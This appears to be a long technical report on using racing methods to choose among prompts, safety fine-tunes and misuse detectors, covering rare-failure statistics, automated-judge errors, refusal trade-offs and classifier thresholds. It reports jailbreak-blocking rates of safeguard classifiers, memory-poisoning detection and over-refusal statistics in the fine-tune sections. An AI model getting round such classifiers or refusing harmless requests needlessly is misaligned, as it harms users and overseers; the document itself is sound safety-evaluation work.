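This is weak protection against luck. If four children are exactly as good as the parent and all five run on every task, the parent has only a one-in-five chance of the top score (ignoring ties), so one of the children will usually replace it. That does no harm if they are equally good, but a slightly worse child can also win by luck.

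The choice of tasks is another source of error. In the main experiments on SWE-Bench Pro Verified, half of each batch was held-out tasks and half came from the records that the language model had used to write the children. A child that is four points better than its rival on the held-out tasks but six points worse on the others loses the race. Liu and colleagues include this discrepancy in their error bound and note that running the same tasks more often can't remove it.

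In *HERO*, Lu, Ossowski and colleagues (2026) develop prompts for models that write database queries and Python programs, and they replace a prompt only if the new one improves on it by a minimum amount. A new prompt scores +1 on an item if it fixes one that the current prompt fails, −1 if it breaks one that the current prompt passes, and 0 otherwise. The average score, $\hat\Delta$, is the net number of fixes per item.

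All new prompts first run on the same group of items. The method then always gives the next group to the leader. The challenger with the highest optimistic estimate, $\hat\Delta + z\hat\sigma$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard error and z is fixed in advance, gets more items only if that estimate is above a margin τ. When the budget runs out or the decision is clear, the leader replaces the current prompt if its $\hat\Delta$ is above τ.

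Suppose that z is 1, τ is 0.02 and three prompts have each run on 100 items:

| Prompt | Fixed | Broken | Net fixes per item | Standard error | Optimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.039 | 0.119 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.037 | 0.077 |
| C | 3 | 8 | −0.05 | 0.033 | −0.017 |

The leader, A, gets more items. So does the challenger, B, because it could still be a worthwhile improvement. C gets none unless A and B start doing much worse. In effect, each new prompt races against the current one.

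The winner's curse inflates the leader's $\hat\Delta$. On each of their four benchmarks, Lu and colleagues also judged every round's new prompts on items from the same set of 250. Where the benchmark was large enough, they reduced the resulting risk by keeping every prompt that passed the margin and choosing among them at the end on separate data.

HERO's offline stage, which does all of this, raised the share of correct programs by an average of 7.6 percentage points over the starting prompts. It also did better than four other prompt-improvement methods that used about the same number of evaluations. But HERO also gives the language model examples of earlier successes and failures, and removing these lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 59.2% on one benchmark. The main results don't include a similar test of the rule for allocating items, so it is unclear how many evaluations that rule saved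 or whether testing every prompt on the same number of items would have led to different choices.

### When the savings are large

A race saves most when some candidates are clearly weak, and a search that keeps inventing prompts produces many of these at first. Zehle and colleagues observed that CAPO's early rounds generated poor prompts, which the races removed, and that the quality of new prompts then gradually improved. The gaps between datasets also suggest what made elimination easy. With Llama-3.3-70B, the results were:

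| Dataset | Accuracy of starting prompts | Accuracy after CAPO | Evaluations saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subj (opinion or fact) | 62.0% | 91.6% | 59% |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 97.7% | 98.3% | 52% |
| AG News | 87.1% | 88.8% | 51% |
| GSM8K | 44.3% | 73.7% | 50% |
| SST-5 (film reviews) | 58.5% | 62.3% | 37% |

On Subj and GSM8K, some prompts were far better than others, so the races could drop the weak ones early. On COPA, almost every prompt was about equally accurate, yet racing saved half of the evaluations, probably because CAPO subtracts a penalty for length from each prompt's score. Each prompt's penalty is the same on every item, so it adds no noise. If two prompts give the same answers on the first 30 items, the longer one is behind by a constant amount, and the t-test can detect that immediately. Part of the 44% saving may therefore come from dropping long prompts rather than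 inaccurate ones. A race on accuracy alone would probably save less on a dataset like COPA.

On SST-5, where the candidates were close and their scores were noisy, racing saved between 22% and 37% across the three models. A tester choosing among a few carefully prepared models should plan for savings closer to these figures than to 60%, since there may be no clearly weak candidates to drop.

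## How could a race choose among safety fine-tunes?

A safety fine-tune is a version of a language model trained further to reduce harmful behaviour. A developer may have dozens, made with different data, methods or settings, and can release only one. Nobody appears to have published a race among safety fine-tunes, so the design below applies the method to a new case. Existing work on choosing language models with few evaluations has other aims. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026), for example, is about finding the model with the best score on a fixed benchmark.

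The closest published case, *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026), chose among fine-tunes of five models that can answer in Arabic, but did not use a race. It carried out 130 test runs, each on all 12,077 prompts of a safety benchmark, for a total of about 1.6 million answers. For each model, it considered only the fine-tunes that refused at least 90% of the harmful prompts and chose the one that refused the fewest harmless ones. The chosen fine-tunes refused between 14% and 23% of harmless prompts. Those trained only to refuse soon refused more than 80% of harmless prompts, and a race would have dropped them after about 20 harmless prompts instead of testing them on all 10,823.

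### Items and scores

An item can be a single prompt or a whole conversation. For a conversation, the tester writes the user's turns in advance, so that all candidates face the same questions, and counts the conversation as a failure if any answer is harmful. The conversation is one item however many turns it has, because its answers influence one another. If another model plays the user and reacts to each answer, the candidates come to face different questions, and comparing them within the block removes less noise.

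*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) sorts answers into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. Only unsafe compliance is a failure on a harmful prompt, but on a harmless prompt a refusal is a failure too. Counting refusals alone is less accurate, because an answer that doesn't refuse may still be safe. People who checked 44 such answers to harmful prompts for Zbib and colleagues found that 25 were harmful, nine mixed a refusal with some help, six were confused and four steered the user somewhere safe.

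Both kinds of failure must count, since a model that refuses everything would win a race on harm alone. Al Hasan and Biswas measured both in 21 open-weight models. These are four of their results on OR-Bench, a set of prompts near the border between harmless and harmful:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
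| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03, so a model's refusal rate barely helps predict how often it gives harmful answers. Fine-tunes of a single model may show more of a trade-off. When Zbib and colleagues trained their chosen versions further on pairs of better and worse answers, the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts rose or fell together in all four models they measured directly.

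### Three ways to combine harm and refusals

Suppose four candidates have these true failure rates:

| Candidate | Harmful prompts answered unsafely | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 14% |
| B | 1% | 6% |
| C | 3% | 2% |
| D | 1.5% | 9% |

A race could use a weighted score. The tester decides that a harmful answer is w times as bad as a needless refusal, multiplies the harm rate by w, and adds the refusal rate. The model with the lowest total wins. C wins if w is below 2, B if it is between 2 and 16, and A if it is higher. Researchers use very different weights. Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, train small models with a weight of 0.99 on safety and 0.01 on helpfulness. *SLIM* (2026), which presents a way of merging models, gives equal weight to refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. Counting needless refusals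 changes the ranking of some of the methods it compares.

In F-Race with pass/fail scores, a harmful answer counts as much as a needless refusal, so the mix of prompts sets the weight w. It is 1 when there are equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and 9 when nine prompts in ten are harmful.

A tester can also race on harm and set a limit on refusals. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) treats a method as fit for deployment only if it refuses at most 10% of harmless prompts. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an elimination method for such limits. After each round, the tester ranks the candidates that appear to meet the limit by their main score, ranks the rest below them by how close they come to the limit, and drops a fixed number from the bottom. With a 10% limit, the order in the example is B, D, C, A. Halving the field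 leaves B and D, and then B.

Li and colleagues tested the method on prompts for summarizing text. Its chosen prompts achieved more than 80% of the best permitted score on one dataset and more than 90% on the other, compared with 20% to 50% for simpler methods. They also show that the problem gets harder when the best candidate is close to the limit. Showing that B's refusal rate of 6% is below 10% takes about 300 harmless prompts (for an 80% chance of success at the 5% level). If B refused 9%, it would take about 5,400.

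A tester who doesn't want to set a weight or a limit can keep every candidate that no other beats on both harm and refusals, a set economists call the *Pareto frontier*. In the example, B beats D on both, so the tester drops D and keeps the other three. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) used elimination to find the frontier among language models from human preferences on coding, maths and following instructions, and three models remained. In a race, the tester would drop D once some rival is significantly better on both harm and refusals. Each of the two tests can use the full 5% level for that pair, because a wrong drop requires both to be significant and at least one to be a false positive.

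Shan and colleagues drop a model only if another is strictly better on every count, which works badly when failures are rare. On OR-Bench, neither Falcon3-7B nor Qwen-2.5-32B gave a harmful answer, but Falcon refused 9.47% of harmless prompts and Qwen 0.17%. Going by these figures, the strict rule keeps Falcon because the two tie on harmful answers. Zbib and colleagues use the more common definition, which also drops a model that ties with another on one count and is worse on the other. Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2025), in *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback*, look for the frontier among only the candidates that meet set limits. Their method did much better than race-like methods and than a two-stage approach that first finds the permitted candidates and then compares them.

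Racing on harm with a refusal limit is probably the most practical option. It produces one winner, and a developer can explain a limit to users more easily than a weight. The frontier is useful when nobody has yet decided how many refusals are acceptable.

### When failures are rare

Harmful answers may be so rare that a race takes thousands of prompts to separate two candidates. If candidates with failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ run on separate prompts, the number each one needs is about

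$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, n is about 4,700.

Running both candidates on the same prompts helps only if they often fail on the same ones. Suppose both fail on 0.3% of prompts, only the weaker one fails on another 0.7%, and only the better one fails on another 0.2%. About 2,800 prompts are then enough to tell them apart. But the candidates differ on fewer than one prompt in 100, and only those prompts count towards Cochran's Q or the sign test. A sign test needs at least six such prompts to drop a candidate, and finding six takes nearly 700 prompts on average. Refusals are usually more common than these failures, so a race with a refusal limit can drop the worst over-refusers long before there is much evidence about harm.

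A candidate that passes every prompt may also have a nonzero failure rate. One that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 prompts in a row. Al Hasan and Biswas report a failure rate of 0.00% ± 0.00 for models that never failed. Their margins of error for other models imply that OR-Bench contains about 650 harmful prompts, so by the same calculation, a model with no failures could have a true rate as high as 0.46%. Falcon3-7B, which had no failures, may be no safer than Llama-3-8B, whose 0.30% rate corresponds to two failures.

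### Errors by an automated judge

People can't read every answer in a race, so testers use another language model as a judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out how its mistakes change the results. If a candidate's true failure rate is f, the judge reports on average

$$p = f\,q_1 + (1-f)(1-q_0)$$

where $q_1$ is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and $q_0$ the share of harmless ones that it passes. (Fiedler applies the formula to correct answers, but it works the same way for harmful ones.) With $q_1$ = 90% and $q_0$ = 98%, true rates of 1% and 0.5% become 2.88% and 2.44%. The order is still right, but most of the flags are false alarms. Telling the candidates apart on separate prompts now takes about 21,000 prompts each instead of 4,700.

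The ranking can reverse if the judge's error rates differ between candidates. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of the safer candidate's harmless answers and 2% of the other's, the safer one appears to fail 3.4% of the time and loses the race.

Solving the formula for f gives the Rogan–Gladen correction,

$$f = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

for which people must label some answers to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$. Estimating them once and reusing them for every candidate is risky. In Fiedler's test on biology questions, one model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than another, but a judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates increased the apparent deficit to 33 points.

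Judges of harm have similar problems. Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judges that agreed almost perfectly about needless refusals (correlation 0.99) but poorly about harmful answers (0.36). One put Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers on ToxiGen, a hate-speech benchmark, at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. They disagreed most about answers with disclaimers or partial help, and safety training may well change how often a model writes these.

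A common remedy is a panel of judges, such as the majority vote of three in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026). But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared judges with over 6,600 human labels, found that judges on a panel make many of the same errors. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the model that wrote the answers. The study probably understates how accurate judges would be in a race, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful.

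When failures are rare, people can check every answer the judge flags. In the example, removing the false alarms cuts the prompts needed per candidate from 21,000 to about 5,200, and people read only about 280 flagged answers in total. They should also read a random sample of unflagged answers, because the judge may miss more failures by one candidate than by another.

### Harder prompts

A tester can save many more evaluations by choosing prompts that are likely to cause failures. Suppose that 5% of harmful prompts are hard, and that the weaker candidate fails on 16% of these and 0.2% of the rest, or about 1% overall. The better candidate fails half as often on both kinds. On hard prompts alone, the failure rates are 16% and 8%, and the tester needs about 260 prompts per candidate instead of 4,700.

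The race then measures the failure rate on hard prompts, which can favour the wrong candidate. Suppose X fails on 8% of hard prompts and 1% of ordinary ones, while Y fails on 16% and 0.1%. X wins on the hard set, but its overall failure rate is 1.35% and Y's is about 0.9%. To estimate the overall rate, the tester must run the candidates on both hard and ordinary prompts and weight the results by how common each kind is, 0.05 and 0.95 in this example. The tester still needs many ordinary prompts, because a candidate that passes 300 of them without a failure could still have a failure rate of 1% on them, which would add almost a percentage point to its overall rate.

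The way the tester finds hard prompts can also make the race unfair. Choosing prompts that one candidate failed in an earlier test puts that candidate at a disadvantage, while using prompts from a candidate's training data gives it an advantage. The tester can avoid both problems by selecting prompts that several models outside the race failed, and keeping those prompts out of the candidates' training data.

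### The worst prompts at deployment

A low average failure rate can hide a few prompts on which a model fails often. Suppose candidate A gives a harmful answer to each harmful prompt 0.1% of the time, while B fails half the time on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest. B's average failure rate is 0.005%, a twentieth of A's. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing all of B's bad prompts. But a user who finds one needs about two tries to get a harmful answer, and can share the prompt with others.

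Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate from a small test how bad the worst prompts will be among a much larger number. They first measure each prompt's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that one sampled answer shows the harmful behaviour. They then convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small values, suggests a simple pattern among the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then

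$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The worst of n prompts should score about as high as the top 1/n of all prompts, so setting S to 1/n gives the forecast:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1%. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. At the same rate, it falls to 3.1 for 10,000 prompts and 2.0 for 100,000. The worst of 10,000 prompts should therefore produce harm about 5% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

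The same line gives two other measures of risk: the share of prompts whose p exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer when each prompt runs once. The second can be high even if p is small for every prompt. For example, if each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using prompts that asked about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes less computation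 than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The forecast assumes that prompts in deployment will be of the same kind as those in the test, and that attackers won't adapt. A hard test set built by searching for failures doesn't meet the first assumption. Jones and colleagues note that such a search can also find failures too rare to occur in use.

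This method needs many answers per prompt, unlike an ordinary race. At 100 answers each, 1,000 prompts take 100,000 evaluations per candidate, so a tester would probably use it only for the finalists. Only the ten highest scores matter, so Jones and colleagues suggest dropping prompts that are unlikely to produce one of them, which is in effect a race among prompts.

### The best candidate may still be unsafe

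A race always produces a winner, even if every candidate is unsafe. Li and colleagues assume that at least one candidate meets the safety limit, but their method still returns one if none does. Strict limits can easily rule out every candidate. When Zbib and colleagues raised the required refusal rate for harmful prompts from 90% to 95%, no tested version of Fanar, one of their five models, met it.

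The developer therefore needs an absolute limit on the failure rate, set before the race, and a separate test of the winner on new prompts. Passing 300 prompts without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the winner's failure rate is below 1%, but a candidate with a true rate of 0.5% would do that only 22% of the time. If the test used 2,000 prompts and allowed up to 12 failures, a candidate at 0.5% would pass about 80% of the time and one at 1% less than 5% of the time. If the winner fails, the developer shouldn't keep testing the other candidates at the same standard until one passes, because each attempt is another chance for an unsafe candidate to pass by chance.

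The test certifies one trained model. If the developer plans to repeat the training, the candidate is the training recipe, and the test should include several models trained with that recipe. Zbib and colleagues trained each chosen version three times with different random seeds. Fanar reached 90% in two of the three runs, and its average was 89.95%.

A fine-tune can also meet an overall limit and still do poorly with one group of users. The chosen fine-tunes refused 90% to 93% of harmful prompts on the main benchmark, which is mostly in standard Arabic, but only 35% to 89% of those in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. The automated judge was also less accurate on the Arabizi prompts, agreeing with people on 77.5% of answers, so the exact rates are uncertain. A developer who expects such prompts should set a separate limit for them and check more of the answers by hand.

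## How could a race choose among misuse detectors?

A misuse detector is a classifier that reads requests, answers or whole accounts and flags the ones that look harmful. A race can choose among several detectors, but the tester can't just count how often each one is right, because missing a harmful case and flagging a harmless one are errors that differ greatly in how often they happen and how serious they are. *Recall* is the share of harmful cases that a detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

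### Why a balanced test set misleads

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Detector X has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Detector Y has 85% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 97% | 92.5% |
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 85 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 7.8% |

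Balanced accuracy averages the scores on harmful and harmless cases, so it corresponds to a test set with equal numbers of each. X scores higher on such a set, but in traffic it catches ten more harmful requests than Y and raises about 9,000 more false alarms. Ordinary accuracy is no better, because a detector that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time.

Whether X's ten extra catches are worth the false alarms depends on what each error costs. Write π for the share of requests that are harmful, $c_M$ for the cost of a miss and $c_F$ for the cost of a false alarm. X is the better choice if

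$$\frac{c_M}{c_F} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{\text{difference in false positive rate}}{\text{difference in recall}}$$

Here the right-hand side is 9,999 × 0.009/0.10, or about 900. If 5% of requests were harmful, it would be only 1.7.

Real detectors can differ by as much as X and Y. *Escalate or Close* (2026) converted test results for web-attack detectors into daily volumes for a service that receives ten million requests a day, one in a thousand of them an attack. One detector would raise about 31,000 false alarms a day, more than ten times as many as another. But it would send fewer uncertain requests to a slower second check, about 60,500 a day compared with 99,300, so the better choice depends on what that check costs.

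Small test sets can't show that a false-alarm rate is very low. When *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service, it found no false alarms in three categories, each with 115 to 118 harmless English cases. The true rate could still be 3.2%, which would mean 32,000 false alarms in the example.

### Setting the threshold

Most detectors score each request and flag it if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but raises more false alarms. X and Y could even be the same detector at two thresholds, so a tester who leaves every candidate at its default setting may be comparing only the default thresholds.

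The simplest remedy is to give all candidates the same false positive rate and race them on recall. Before the race, the tester runs each candidate on a separate set of harmless requests and picks the threshold at which it flags, say, 0.1% of them. This set must be large, because with 10,000 requests the threshold depends on only the ten highest scores, and the true false positive rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.17%. Harmless requests are easy to find. When only one request in 10,000 is harmful, the tester can use unlabelled traffic as the harmless set, since the harmful requests add at most 0.01 percentage points to the share flagged.

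Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used a rule of this kind for a pair of classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude, one for requests and one for answers. They tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attempts to get past the safeguards, subject to limits on false positives. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to refusals in longer conversations and wrongly flag at most 5% of single requests. On OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, they could add at most five points to refusals. The chosen system blocked 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded model, and refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 real conversations. An earlier prototype without this emphasis on false positives had refused about 44% of traffic.

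Detectors that flag harmless requests at the same rate on one dataset may flag them at different rates on another. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrated two later Anthropic systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In production, one refused 0.073% of requests and the other 0.038%. They also found that a detector calibrated in the same way flagged more harmless scientific requests than its rivals.

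The choice of harmless cases can matter far more than that. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) re-examined a detector that looks for tampering with AI agents' stored memory. Its developers had measured false alarms on sessions that contained a failed attack. On ordinary harmless sessions, the detector raised false alarms 41% of the time, because it flagged every session in which the agent consulted its memory before sending something. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) likewise found that detectors with few false alarms on one benchmark blocked many legitimate requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

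The right false positive rate depends on traffic volume and on who reviews the flags. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) used a single detector of malicious software packages in two settings. For PyPI, the public index of Python packages, a false positive rate of 0.1% gave about two false alarms a day. A company that uses far fewer packages could accept a nominal rate of 10% in return for 90% recall, and its engineers saw 46 false alarms in 37 days. No attack occurred in that period, so the reported accuracy of 97.1% implies an actual false positive rate of 2.9%.

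### Stating the cost of each error

Some detectors have no threshold to adjust. A language model asked whether a request is harmful may answer only yes or no, and the tester can't easily give it the same false positive rate as its rivals. The alternative is to put a price on each error and choose the detector with the lowest average cost per request:

$$\pi\,c_M\,(1-\text{recall}) + (1-\pi)\,c_F\,(\text{false positive rate})$$

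In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose detectors of cyber misuse in a similar way. Most of their candidates were *activation probes*, small classifiers that read the internal state of the model they protect. The researchers set each threshold on validation data by minimizing a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for misses and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

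These weights apply to error rates, not to single errors. Because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones, a single miss can count for far more than a single false alarm even when the false-alarm rate has ten times the weight. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the formula above gives the same result as weights of 50 on false alarms and 5 on misses when a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. It gives the same result as weights of 50 and 1 when a miss is about 200 times as bad. X wins narrowly with the first pair of weights, and Y wins with the second.

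Kramár and colleagues report results for both weightings. The first three columns below show error rates on short requests with misses weighted at 5, and the last two show the weighted error over all nine test sets.

| Detector | Ordinary requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Attacks missed | Weighted error, misses at 5 | Weighted error, misses at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 2.04% | 1.32% |
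| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 2.21% | 0.94% |
| Probe designed by an automated search | 0.1% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 2.53% | 0.96% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 2.64% | 0.88% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 6.18% | 1.63% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify requests, falls from first to fourth of these five when misses count for less. Another probe, not shown here, rises from ninth to third in the full comparison, although it misses 92% of the attacks in one test set. Kramár and colleagues started with a weight of 1 for misses and raised it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. A tester should choose this weight before the race, since changing it afterwards can change the winner.

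### Building the blocks

A race on traffic as it arrives would see one harmful request in 10,000 and learn almost nothing about recall. The tester therefore has to add harmful items and correct for their number. One way is to build each block from one harmful item and 100 harmless ones. A detector's score for the block is its estimated cost per request:

$$\pi\,c_M \times \text{misses} + (1-\pi)\,c_F \times \frac{\text{false alarms}}{100}$$

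If a miss does 2,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, each miss adds 0.2 to the score and each false alarm adds 0.01. X averages 0.020 and Y averages 0.031, which match their average harm per request in traffic, so X is the better detector under this assumption.

F-Race would choose Y, because ranks don't reflect the size of Y's rare but large losses. X usually has a false alarm among the 100 harmless items, so if the two detectors' errors are independent, Y has the lower loss in 53% of blocks and X in 17%, and they tie in the rest. A race on loss should therefore compare averages, using paired t-tests or the confidence sequences described earlier. It also needs enough blocks to include a fair number of misses before the first elimination.

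The problem doesn't arise when all candidates have the same false positive rate. Each block is then a single harmful item that a detector either catches or misses, and F-Race works as it does for any pass/fail test. This design also uses fewer evaluations, because harmless items are needed only to set the thresholds and to check the winner's false positive rate at the end.

In either design, the tester should weight each kind of request by its share of real traffic. In the table above, the selected probe flags more ordinary requests than Gemini 2.5 Flash but fewer harmless security questions. If 1% of requests are security questions, Flash has the lower false positive rate overall, 0.44% compared with 0.76%. At 5%, the two rates are equal. At a company that sells security software, the probe would probably raise fewer false alarms.

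### Why the area under the curve doesn't suit a race

Researchers often compare detectors by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which needs no threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For P harmful items with scores $s_i$ and N harmless items with scores $s_j$, and no ties,

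$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{PN}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the harmful item scores higher and 0 if it doesn't. The sum runs over pairs, so an item has no score of its own. A harmful item with a score of 0.7 contributes a lot if most harmless items score 0.2 and little if most score 0.8. A race needs a result for each candidate on each new block, and the AUC exists only for a whole set. The tester could make every block a pair of one harmful and one harmless item, and record whether the detector scores them in the right order. The average over such blocks does estimate the AUC, but it wastes data by comparing each item with only one other.

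The AUC also gives little weight to the thresholds that matter in deployment. False positive rates below 0.1% make up a thousandth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so a detector that catches nothing there loses at most 0.001 of AUC. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), probes beat a prompted Llama-3.1-8B on AUC but had lower recall at a 1% false positive rate. At that rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%.

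Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, average recall over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, so half the weight falls on rates below 1%. They consider this average less noisy than recall at a single rate. But it is still calculated over a whole set of examples, so it suits a final comparison of the survivors better than the race.

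### Slow and uncertain labels

A race can't run faster than its labels arrive. A user may report a false alarm within a day, while an investigation of an abusive account can take weeks. If the tester updates the scores as labels come in, the early rounds include most of the false alarms but few of the misses, and detectors like X drop out too soon. The tester can avoid this by waiting the same time for every request, say 30 days, before using it in the race.

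People also don't have to label every request, because only the requests on which two detectors disagree affect the comparison, as with the decisive items in a pass/fail race. X and Y would disagree on at most about 11,000 requests in a million. A random sample of those disagreements is enough to estimate the difference in cost. But if X flags everything that Y does, only about one in 900 of X's extra flags is a harmful request, so the sample has to be large. Labeling only disagreements can't reveal harmful requests that every detector misses.

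As with automated judges of rare failures, most of the error comes from harmless requests labelled harmful. If reviewers mislabel one harmless request in 1,000, only about 100 of the 1,100 requests labelled harmful really are. X's measured recall then drops from 95% to about 10%, and Y's from 85% to about 8%. The remedy is again to have people check every request labelled harmful.

Published labels have similar weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues found that their automated grading had trouble telling harmless knowledge from information that would help an attacker, and Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors explain some of their detectors' poor results. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how much was at stake in each conversation and removed the ambiguous ones. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the test is easier than real traffic, which includes ambiguous cases.

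### Unequal running costs

One detector can take hundreds of times as much computation to evaluate as another. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give illustrative overheads because the real ones are confidential. In their figures, a separate classifier adds between 0.6% and 25% to the computation of the model it guards, depending on its size, and a simple probe adds 0.1%. The tester should therefore set the race's budget in money or processor time. Once the guarded model has processed an item, probes can run on its stored activations with almost no further computation, so dropping them early saves little. The race saves money mainly on the larger classifiers.

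The score should also include running cost, as a fixed amount per request. If a false alarm costs one dollar, Y's 9,000 fewer false alarms per million requests save 0.9 cents per request. That advantage disappears if Y costs a cent more per request to run than X.

Anthropic's published systems show how much these costs can vary. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later compared four systems, measuring compute relative to a system of that first type:

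| System | Relative compute | Production requests refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

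The last system uses far less computation than the others, about 1% of what the model itself uses, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*. The evidence that it is also the most robust is weaker, because the last three rates in the right-hand column are based on two, five and one discoveries. It also refuses slightly more requests than the system above it. A developer who particularly wants to avoid refusals could reasonably prefer the third system, even though it uses more computation.

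### When two weaker detectors beat the winner

A race finds the best single detector, but a service can run several. Suppose A catches 80 of 100 harmful requests, B catches 70 and C catches 65, each with 500 false alarms per million requests. A race that scores each detector separately would keep A and drop B and C. But if C catches 40 of the 70 that B catches, B and C together catch 95, with at most 1,000 false alarms per million requests. Lowering A's threshold until it also has 1,000 false alarms might raise its catch to 84, which is still fewer than B and C catch together.

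Two detectors can also reduce false alarms if the service acts only when both flag a request. If the errors of X and Y were independent, this rule would catch 81 of the 100 harmful requests with about ten false alarms. Real detectors tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller. Still, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that screening requests with a low-compute detector sometimes gave slightly better results than running their strongest classifier on every request. They think the low-compute detector screened out many requests that would have been false alarms for the strong classifier, but few harmful requests that the strong classifier would have caught.

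Detectors seem to combine best when they work in different ways. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues averaged the scores of several pairs. Combining a probe with a small separate classifier improved results much more than combining two separate classifiers, and the probe's and classifier's scores were also less correlated than those of the two classifiers. They chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which inflates the pairs' results, but equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair. McKenzie and colleagues improved on their probe even by combining it with a classifier that was worse on its own.

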